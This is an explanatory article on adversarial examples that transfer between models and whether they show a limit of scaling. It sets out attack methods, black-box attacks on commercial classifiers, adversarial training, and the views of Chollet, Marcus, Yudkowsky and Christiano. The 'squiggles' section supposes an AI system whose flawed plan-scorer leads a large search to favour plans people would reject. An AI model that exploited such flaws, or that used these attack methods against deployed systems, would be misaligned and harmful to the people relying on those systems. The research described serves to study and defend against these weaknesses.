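# Do adversarial examples that transfer between AI models show a limit of scaling?

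## What an adversarial example is and what "transfer" means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake that a person would not. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the pictures. People see no difference between the two versions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the change is too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store.

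Altered pictures of this kind often fool networks other than the one the attacker used to find them, including networks with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. Some think it is a bad sign for scaling, which means improving AI systems by adding parameters, data and computing power while keeping the same basic method. They argue that if separately trained models make the same mistakes, the mistakes probably come from the method, and a bigger model built the same way would make them too. Others attribute the mistakes to models that are still too small, to the data, or to a faulty comparison with human vision. Most of the terms used in this debate come from image classification.

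### How an attack works

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by passing the input, here a list of pixel values, through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the coefficients in that arithmetic, which are called parameters or weights. The network outputs a probability for every label, and the classifier returns the most probable label.

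Training uses a measure of error called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At 57.7% for "panda", the loss on the panda photograph is 0.55; at 1% it would be 4.6. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training repeatedly shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

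An attacker can use the same calculation against the network by holding the parameters fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the input instead, as the online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains. From this gradient, the attacker can tell whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the loss.

With no limit on changes, anyone could turn a panda into a gibbon by replacing the whole picture, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. A common budget for small images is 8/255, which means that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the attacker's task as finding the change δ, within the budget, that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is the model's parameters,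 x is the original input and y is its correct label. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so actual attacks approximate it.

The cheapest approximation is the gradient-sign attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used on the panda. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

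The one-step attack would be the best possible if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, but in a deep network it isn't, so the gradient at the original image is reliable only near that image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore took many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any pixel that had changed by more than the limit. They tested both attacks on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limit they tested, a change of 2 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. The iterated attack found finer changes that left the content of the picture intact and caused more misclassifications.

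A model may look robust only because the attack on it was weak, so it matters how close the iterated attack comes to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but conceded that such attacks might miss isolated points with higher loss.

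Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, is about 100%. The best robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 71% before that work and 74% after it (the records belong to different networks). Any robust accuracy figure is an upper estimate, since a better attack can only lower it. Replacing a 40-step iterated attack with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, typically lowers it by about one percentage point.

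### Why many small changes add up

An adversarial change of 3% per pixel can overturn a model's confident answer, while random noise of the same size does almost nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.02, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, each by the full budget. Each change adds on average only 0.031 × 0.02, or about 0.0006, to the score, but all 3,072 changes together add about 1.93.

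If a coin flip instead decides the direction of each input's change, the individual contributions are as large as before, but most of them cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. If all the weights have size 0.02, that total is about 0.035, some 55 times smaller than the total from the coordinated change. In a two-class model where a score of 0.85 corresponds to 70% confidence in the correct label, a typical random change moves the confidence by less than one percentage point. The coordinated change lowers it to 25%, which flips the label.

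In general, the shift equals ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. For a fixed budget per pixel, the shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, provided the weights do not shrink to compensate. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Gradient-sign changes with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%, although changes of that size leave such digits easy to read.

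Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are still "too linear" because designers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges to make training easier. Whether or not that is the full explanation, the arithmetic shows how a change too small to notice can make one model fail. It does not explain why a change fitted to one model's weights should work on another's.

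### Transfer

An attacker finds an adversarial example on one model, the source model, and then tries it on another, the target model. The example transfers if it also succeeds against the target. Transfer matters in practice when the attacker lacks full access to the target. Someone with a copy of a model, including its parameters, can compute its gradient directly and use it in what researchers call a white-box attack. Companies often let users see only a model's outputs, which makes the model a black box, but an attacker can still find an adversarial example on a substitute and try it on the target. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker than direct ones. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened kept an accuracy of 46% against direct attack and 64% against examples transferred from other networks.

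*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. It coined the term and also reported transfer, meaning that the same example can fool different networks. In its best-known pictures, the network AlexNet labelled ordinary objects "ostrich" after a barely visible change to each image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, small deliberate changes caused every digit to be misclassified. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

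To test for transfer, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shape on one half and a third network on the other. Changes just large enough to fool the first network every time fooled the network trained on the other half in only 5.9% of cases, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by somewhat more than half, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for noise of the new size was 2.7%. Between the two networks that differed in shape but were trained on the same images, the same enlargement raised the rate from 26% to 98%. When both shape and training data differed, the rate reached 22% at the larger size. Even this early test found transfer across architectures and training sets well above chance, though the rate depended heavily on the size of the changes.

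A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models often give the same wrong answer. They took altered images of digits that a deep network had misclassified and ran them through a much simpler linear classifier. When the linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. They attributed this to different models learning similar weights when trained on the same task.

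Transfer also occurs outside neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five techniques on MNIST, including decision trees and logistic regression (a linear method). When models used the same technique but were trained on separate data, at least 49% of the examples transferred between neural networks and more than 94% between logistic regression models. Rates between different techniques varied widely. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the examples found on logistic regression. The neural network was the hardest target, with rates from under 1% to 38% depending on the source. Some of that spread is an artefact, because the changes found on decision trees were far smaller than the others. Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, seeing only their outputs. After using 800 queries to train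 a substitute, they got error rates of 96% on Amazon's classifier and 89% on Google's.

All of these experiments used small images and few classes, and in the commercial tests the researchers had also supplied the training data. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) moved to ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. It also distinguished untargeted errors, which can be any wrong label, from targeted errors, which must be a particular wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Earlier work had mostly overlooked this distinction. The ostrich errors were targeted, while the panda error was untargeted, because the attack only increased the loss on "panda" and "gibbon" happened to be the result.

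Untargeted attacks transfer much better than targeted ones. Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that five well-known networks all classified correctly and altered them to fool one network at a time. The other four networks then classified only 5% to 39% of the pictures correctly. But when the attack aimed at a chosen label, the other networks returned that label in only 0% to 4% of cases. An untargeted success shows that the target model made an error, but finding out whether it made the same error takes a separate measurement. Targeted attacks transferred better when Liu and colleagues looked for changes that worked on four networks at once, with the fifth returning the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. They also submitted these pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data they did not know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's. By their own subjective count,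 76% of the pictures received irrelevant labels and 18% received labels close to the chosen one.

These changes were much larger than the change to the panda image. Liu and colleagues used an average distortion of about 23 steps out of 255 for the single-network attacks, and found that distortions under 2 steps fooled the source network but did not transfer well. Invisible changes and widely transferable ones are both well documented, but often not for the same picture, so a transfer rate means little unless we also know how much distortion was allowed.

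### What "scaling" may mean

Scaling can refer to several changes, which may not have the same effect on robustness. A developer can give a model more parameters or train it on more data, and either one increases the computation needed for training. Bartoldson and colleagues use a rule of thumb for language models, in which the number of arithmetic operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10²² operations. A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and use more computation when it answers, for instance by having a language model write out a long chain of reasoning first. The image classifiers described above answer in a single pass, so their failures don't show what extra computation at that stage would do.

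Reinforcement learning and adversarial training are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and training strengthens those that earn a high score, rather than having the model match given examples. Adversarial training gives a model attacked inputs, regenerated as it learns, together with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe it as minimising the loss that the attacker is trying to maximise. Both techniques change the training signal, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether that still counts as scaling alone. One argument that it does is that the network and the basic learning procedure stay the same, and much of what is added is computation. Bartoldson and colleagues put a step of adversarial training at nine times the computation of an ordinary one. The argument against is that, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, ordinary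 training does not require resistance to adversarial examples, so somebody has to add that requirement. Usage in the literature does not settle the question. When Bartoldson and colleagues write that progress needs better algorithms and architectures "rather than simply scaling", they mean larger models and datasets with adversarial training already in place.

The ambiguity appears in a 2018 exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, held that nobody could remove the flaws that adversarial examples expose just by using more computing power. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, replied that classifying all slightly altered images correctly probably takes more capacity, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly, but that with enough of both, adversarial training (training on adversarial examples)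 would probably work. Both statements could be literally true, because ordinary training might fail at any affordable size while adversarial training succeeds at a large one. But Yudkowsky also did not expect anyone to have found a competitive form of supervised learning free of such flaws by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning. Settling that part of the disagreement requires results from models trained on adversarial examples, not just from larger models trained in the ordinary way.

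## The view that these failures show a limit of scaling

The limits argument, which infers a limit of scaling from shared failures, has three premises. First, separately trained models fail on the same altered inputs, so the fault lies in the training method and not in any one model. Second, these failures persist when developers add parameters, data and computing power. Third, a system with general intelligence would not fail in this way. If all three premises are true, scaling the present method will not produce general intelligence. Few people assert every part of this argument, and the best-known critics of scaling use different arguments to reach their conclusions.

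Errors that transfer between models more likely come from something the models have in common than from accidental quirks of each training run. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares such quirks to bugs in hurriedly written programs, and points out that different programs would be unlikely to have the same bug. The shared cause could be the method, but the models also learn the same task, usually from similar data, and transfer is not confined to neural networks. The essay itself ends up doubting that adversarial examples condemn the current approach to AI.

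Scaling keeps the training method the same by definition, but it could still reduce the adversarial failures that the method causes. A calculator that rounds its results makes errors however many digits it keeps, but every extra digit makes them about ten times smaller. A training method could likewise cause adversarial failures in models of every size but far fewer in large ones, so the claim that these failures persist with scale needs separate evidence.

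Someone could make the premise about general intelligence true by definition, by counting reliability against an adversary as part of general intelligence. François Chollet and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of relying on scale, make a more substantive claim. They treat the failures as symptoms of a missing ability, mainly the ability to handle situations unlike the training data, and hold that general intelligence requires it. Both say that scaling has not supplied that ability, and neither bases his argument on transfer. Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that more computing power will not remove the failures, but he thinks a system could have human-level abilities and still fail in these ways.

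### Chollet: a defect of curve fitting

Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, set out an early version of his case in a post on the Keras blog, *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). He described a deep network as turning every input into a point in a space with very many dimensions. Each layer bends or stretches that space a little, until the points for lions lie apart from the points for libraries. The network learns how to do this from examples, which must cover the space densely. It can then handle new inputs that are close to those examples, which Chollet called local generalization. He contrasted this with extreme generalization, the human ability to deal with radically new situations using little or no new data. To learn how to land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while people can work out the physics and succeed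 in one or a few.

Chollet used the panda image that is misclassified as a gibbon as evidence that networks are brittle and map inputs to outputs very differently from human perception. In 2019 he made a stronger claim in *Nature*: "There are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks." The article, Heaven's *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool* (2019), also uses "brittleness" for classifiers that failed when an object was rotated and others that mistook an unaltered photograph of a mushroom for a pretzel. Chollet proposed combining networks with program synthesis, where a computer writes code automatically, so his "no fixes" is best read as a claim about deep networks on their own.

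The fullest statement of this view is in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by Chollet and Watson. It describes a large language model as an "interpolative database". The model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so using the model amounts to looking something up. An ordinary database keeps separate entries, but the model stores everything on one continuous curve in a space of many dimensions, so a query can land between two stored items and return a blend of them. This blending explains why the model can return things nobody put into it, and why some of what it returns is wrong.

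The curve holds operations as well as facts. *Deep Learning with Python* traces this idea to Word2Vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues built at Google in 2013. Word2Vec turned each word into a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen". A large language model can hold millions of far more complex operations, such as rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare.

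On this account, a prompt works like an address for something the model has stored. Rewording the prompt shifts the address slightly, so the answer can change even if the meaning doesn't. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice counts too. The book reports that models usually got this right with numbers common in online versions, such as three brothers and two sisters, but soon failed when given others. Similarly, ChatGPT for some months answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question with one kilo of each is all over the web. Developers corrected the answer to that prompt. The book compares this kind of work to whack-a-mole and says that more than 25,000 people work full time on reviewing failures and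 supplying better answers.

The textbook presents adversarial images and sensitivity to wording as the same weakness and calls it inherent to curve fitting. It says that scaling has brought no progress on this weakness, although models are now "four or five orders of magnitude larger" (10,000 to 100,000 times) than in 2017. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict performance from model size, data and computation. Chollet does not accept them as evidence to the contrary, because he thinks the benchmarks behind them mostly reward memorised answers.

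The theory is clear, but the evidence supports only part of it. An attacker has to compute a gradient to find the panda image, whereas the riddle failure came from ordinary changes that any user might make. The panda is therefore evidence about worst-case performance, on inputs chosen to cause failure, while the riddle is much closer to a test of average-case performance, on inputs as they normally occur. If one defect causes both failures, they should improve or worsen together as models change, but the textbook gives no measurements of this. Its main figures on scaling come from ARC-AGI, Chollet's own collection of visual puzzles, which tests how a system handles new problems rather than tampering.

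The database picture also explains the riddle better than it explains the panda. On a continuous curve, nearby addresses should normally return similar answers, and the textbook makes the same point about small changes of wording. A change of a few percent per pixel can flip a confident label only if the curve is very steep in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues show how it can be that steep, because thousands of tiny changes add up. But curve fitting does not require such a steep curve, and adversarial training is an attempt to fit a flatter one.

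Another reason for caution is that some of Chollet's predictions have been wrong. In 2017 he wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into the matching code, which coding models now do, and newer systems have solved some of the puzzles he called out of reach. These successes weaken the claim that whatever makes the models brittle also keeps them from reasoning, though they don't show that the models resist adversarial examples.

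### Marcus: failure outside the training data

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten concerns about the technique and concludes that it must be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence. Marcus is a psychologist at New York University who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. One of his concerns is that deep learning systems handle a large part of a domain well but are still "easily fooled". He cites networks that mistook yellow and black stripes for a school bus, a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. He noted that four years of active research since Szegedy and colleagues' paper had produced no robust solution.

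His explanation goes back to a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, with each number written in binary, so that 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. The training set contained only even numbers. The networks then correctly copied some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example. This happened because even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit never had to switch on during training, and nothing taught the network to copy that digit as it copied the rest. The outcome was the same across a wide range of settings, and adding hidden units or layers did not help.

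The experiment closely resembles the limits argument on a small scale. Several networks, including a larger one, make the same mistake, while a person who understands the rule "repeat the input" does not. But the training data were also at fault. "Repeat the input" and "give the largest even number that is not above the input" fit an all-even training set equally well, and the networks behaved as if they had learned something like the second rule. The experiment shows that a bigger network will not make up for information missing from the data.

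Marcus described the vulnerability to fooling as an extension of this problem. He argued that networks do well close to their core training data and start to break down further out. This explains the stripes and the stickered sign better than the panda, because the altered panda is, pixel for pixel, almost identical to an ordinary photograph. He could reply that direction matters more than distance. If natural photographs hardly vary in the direction of the attack, a network trained on them learns little about that direction, just as a network trained only on even numbers learns little about the last binary digit. That reply is plausible, but it suggests that adding training images that do vary in that direction would help. Marcus allowed that widening the training data can help, more in two-dimensional vision than in language. But in Heaven's article, Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student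 at Berkeley, and his colleagues warn that training a network against one kind of attack could weaken it against others.

In Marcus's paper, the evidence closest to the premise about shared failures concerns text. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about a passage by picking out words from it. When they inserted a distracting sentence, such as one about a made-up quarterback in a made-up championship, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. More than one model clearly had this weakness, but the average does not show that they gave the same wrong answers.

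Marcus also conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. The limit he describes is therefore practical, because real data are finite and the world keeps producing cases that they do not cover.

By 2022 the debate had moved to language models and scaling laws. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Marcus objected that the laws describe how well models predict words, which is not the same as "genuine comprehension". He added that the laws are observed regularities and could stop holding, as Moore's law on computer chips arguably did. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020) faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Later models are far better at reasoning, which weakens that part of his evidence but not his doubt about what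 the laws measure.

The essay mentions an apple that a network labelled "iPod" because someone had put a piece of paper with that word in front of it. This is weak evidence about adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the note was large and legible, and the network responded to a word that was in the picture but gave it far too much weight. As a remedy, Marcus proposed a hybrid of neural networks and symbols, which are explicit codes that a system manipulates by rules, as in algebra. A rule for copying x works for any x, so a system that applied it would have passed his test with odd numbers.

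### Yudkowsky: capable, but not faithful to human concepts

In a 2018 comment that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes at length, Yudkowsky doubted whether the result of gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which networks learn, would match the concepts that people had in mind. He allowed that it could produce cognition on a par with humans, since even natural selection can do that given enough computing power, so his comment is not an argument about how capable AI can become.

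In the set of all possible images, a boundary separates those that people would call birds from the rest. Training fits a function to labelled photographs from both sides. The learned boundary can match the human one for nearly every natural image and still have thin spikes and dents elsewhere. These are the "squiggles", which Yudkowsky described as special inputs that were not in the training distribution but look typical by its standards, and that break the meaning people intended. He expected a powerful intelligence to be able to find them, but he did not call the problem hopeless, and said he would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

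Such errors can be extremely rare and still do harm. Suppose an AI system uses a learned function to score plans, and one plan in a billion gets a top score even though people would reject it. A test on a million random plans would miss the flaw 99.9% of the time. A search through a trillion plans would encounter about a thousand of these errors and would tend to select them because of their high scores. The essay makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a function that is almost always right on natural inputs is not a safe guide for an enormous search.

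A more powerful optimiser would not easily solve the problem. Yudkowsky argued that anything able to reproduce humanlike cognition within such a detailed boundary would be too powerful for people to assume it is neutral, as they can assume gradient descent is. In his reply, Christiano proposed adversarial training, which needs a definition of the permitted attacks and correct labels for the attacked inputs. A reader pointed out in a comment below the essay that neither is easy to supply when the adversary is a superintelligence trying to reshape the world.

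So Yudkowsky accepts the premise that scale will not remove the failures, at least with any realistic amount of computing, but rejects the premise that general intelligence rules them out. If he is right, the limits argument fails, and developers face a safety problem, because they could build a highly capable system and still be unable to rely on its concepts matching theirs. He may doubt current methods on other grounds. A critical essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, says he apparently thinks they will not scale to general intelligence. That would be a separate claim, which the squiggles do not support.

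### From "brittle" to "does not understand"

Chollet's and Marcus's arguments depend on inferring a lack of understanding from the failures, which Yudkowsky does not do. In his Keras post, Chollet concluded from the panda example that deep learning models have no understanding of their input, "at least not in any human sense". According to the textbook, "rewrite" and "rephrase" describe the same task, so users would not have to search for the better word if the model understood the request. Marcus remarked that no healthy person would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle.

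This view has some merit. If a student solves a problem but fails when only the names change, a teacher will suspect that the student memorised the answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues which shows that a model can also be right almost all the time without having learned the rule. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A person would soon notice that every point lies at one of two distances from the centre. After a million training points, the network made no errors on ten million samples. But its boundary was an ellipsoid, and along most of its axes it lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network misclassified some points on the spheres even though random sampling had not found any.

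The experiment supports the conclusion that the network had not learned the exact rule, which is narrower than the claim that it lacked understanding. The network had learned something close enough to the rule to be right ten million times. A failure found by deliberate search shows that the match is imperfect but gives little evidence of how imperfect. An argument from such a failure to a limit on general ability also needs a reason to think that the missing part matters elsewhere.

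Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, offered such a reason in Heaven's article. He said that a person still sees a lion in a doctored picture that a network labels "library" because the person has a mental model of lions built from features such as ears, tail and mane, and can ignore incidental detail. Networks have no good model of how to pick out what matters. Since almost every task requires this, a general weakness at it would limit a system well beyond image recognition. But the article also attributes some of the failures to the training data. Networks that learned from flat pictures have trouble recognizing objects from unfamiliar angles, and learning in a three-dimensional environment should help with that. Such failures could decrease without any change in the basic method.

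Robustness does not prove understanding either. A program that answers "panda" to every picture understands nothing, yet no attack will change its answer. Chollet tests understanding with completely new problems, and by that test he judged that o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, showed signs of "genuine fluid intelligence". He based this on unfamiliar puzzles rather than resistance to adversarial inputs, so in practice he did not treat robustness as a condition of intelligence. He does not regard o3 as a success for scaling, because it used a great deal of computation while working on each puzzle, which the textbook treats as a departure from fitting a fixed curve. Someone who counts computation used during answering as scaling would draw the opposite conclusion from the same result.

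## The view that larger models, more data and adversarial training will remove them

Christiano made the optimistic case to Yudkowsky in 2018. He said that a robust classifier needs a larger network and more data than an ordinary one, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably produce it. He called this "the most reasonable guess right now" and asked Yudkowsky whether he wanted to predict the opposite, in an exchange reproduced in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

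Christiano's guess contradicts the limits argument's second premise, that the failures persist with scale, but not the first. Separately trained networks might share failures because they are all too small, saw too little data, or never trained against an attacker. Fixing only one of these problems might then achieve little. An adversarially trained network that stopped improving despite ample data and parameters would refute his guess, but he did not say how much of each would be enough.

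### Training against the attacker

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem with another nested inside it:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the perturbation budget allows, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker searches for the change δ that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer searches for parameters θ that minimize the average of those losses (the outer minimum). Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

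The training program alternates between the two parts. For CIFAR-10, it runs the iterated attack on a batch of photographs, starting from a random point within the budget of 8 and taking seven steps that each change a pixel value by up to 2. It then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs, using their correct labels. Each adjustment changes the network slightly, so the program has to search for new alterations on the next batch.

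This procedure could fail in principle, because the worst change for the old parameters may not be the worst for the new ones. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the attacker finds the exact maximum, a small step that lowers the loss at the current worst change also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

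How robust a network becomes depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Networks trained with the one-step gradient-sign attack, with large changes allowed, learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this attack produces and had no robustness against the iterated attack. If training makes the loss small for every change in the allowed set S, then no attack within S can succeed, including new ones. The guarantee does not extend to changes outside S.

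Network size also matters, as Mądry and colleagues illustrated with a drawing. A straight line may separate two groups of points. If each point becomes a small square, representing all the permitted changes to one image, the line may cut through some of the squares, and separating them takes a more intricate boundary. To test this on MNIST, they started with a tiny network, with two pattern detectors in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. When trained against the iterated attack, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate classifiers. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked images fell.

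In the same experiments, adversarial examples transferred less well when the networks were larger or had trained against a stronger attack, and the gradients of the source and target networks became less alike. Transfer should not have declined if larger networks simply repeated the common mistakes of smaller ones. But the networks were small by later standards, so the trend might not continue.

The largest MNIST network kept an accuracy of 89% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, but the CIFAR-10 network kept only 46%. Adversarial training also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images to 87%, compared with 95% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to do better, and the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has since risen to 74%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024.

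A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that adversarial training only patches symptoms, by teaching a network to rely less on certain features. The essay describes some evidence against this. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, then tested it with attacks that limit the total change to the image instead. Accuracy did not fall far until the changes were large, and many of those changes altered what the digit looked like to a person. One attack removed part of the loop of a 9, so that it read as a 4 or a 7. A patch against one type of attack should not have had that effect. But the essay also notes that some of the other changes were meaningless speckle, and that attacks which don't use gradients can still beat such networks.

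### Why robustness may need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 that classified almost all of its training images correctly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The network had enough capacity to fit its training images, but its robustness did not carry over to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the weaker result on CIFAR-10 came from having too little data, and they studied a simple case in which they could prove how much data robustness requires.

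The Gaussian model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each example is a list of d numbers. Examples of one class scatter around a centre θ and those of the other around −θ, with independent bell-curve noise on every number. Each coordinate of θ has a typical size of 1, and the noise is larger, with a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d.

A single example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier here. Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner uses its one example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 coordinates. A new example's score averages about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is wrong far less than 1% of the time.

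An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.25 can make the learner mislabel roughly half of the new examples. As with the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, the attacker can shift the score by 0.25 times the sum of the sizes of the weights. The weights average about 4.1 in size, mostly because of noise, so the shift is about 10,200. If the learner averages four examples instead, the noise in the weights halves and their average size falls to about 2.2. The attacker can then shift the score by only 5,400, and errors under attack are again far below 1%.

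The difference between four examples and one is small, but it grows with the number of input dimensions, d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed budget ε, robust learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d. An input with sixteen times as many dimensions would therefore require about four times as many examples, while ordinary learning would still need only one. They also proved that no learning algorithm can reduce the number needed for robust learning by more than a factor of about log d. With fewer examples than this lower limit, every learned classifier is wrong on nearly half of the attacked examples, about as often as guessing.

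In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training examples. When the examples are few and noisy, they give little information about θ, and the estimate is small enough to fit within the budget. The attacker subtracts it from new examples of one class and adds it to those of the other, after which no learner can use the training data to tell the two classes apart. The attack depends on the training examples and not on the learner, so the same change works against every algorithm and architecture. In this model, transfer comes from a shortage of data, and more data removes it. But the proof assumes that all the learners train on the same examples, and Szegedy and colleagues found some transfer even between networks trained on entirely different examples.

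Real photographs are not Gaussian clusters, and the amount of data needed for robustness depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model, every number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two values needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues built a similar thresholding step into an MNIST network, it needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. The step added no capacity, so a better design provided some of the robustness that proponents of the optimistic view expect from scale. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. High robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy on photographs.

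They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given level of robust accuracy required many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how much data robust classification of photographs would require.

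The extra data may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts: whether a prediction stays the same when someone alters the input, and whether it was correct to begin with. A developer can measure and improve the first part without knowing the correct answer, and using unlabelled images to do so improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Unlabelled images are far easier to get than labelled ones, and people see a great many. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* estimated that a child sees about 9.5 billion frames in ten years, almost a thousand times the commenter's figure for ImageNet, though the comparison is very rough because successive frames are nearly identical.

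Adversarial training can lower a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs (its clean accuracy), and more data does not always reduce this loss. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in simple Gaussian and binary models, additional examples can widen the gap in clean accuracy between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one, before still more data begins to shrink it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that in some cases extra data even lowers the robust classifier's clean accuracy. Both results concern clean accuracy, so they do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues. But a developer who adds a moderate amount of data could see the trade-off get worse and wrongly conclude that data doesn't help.

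### The law of robustness

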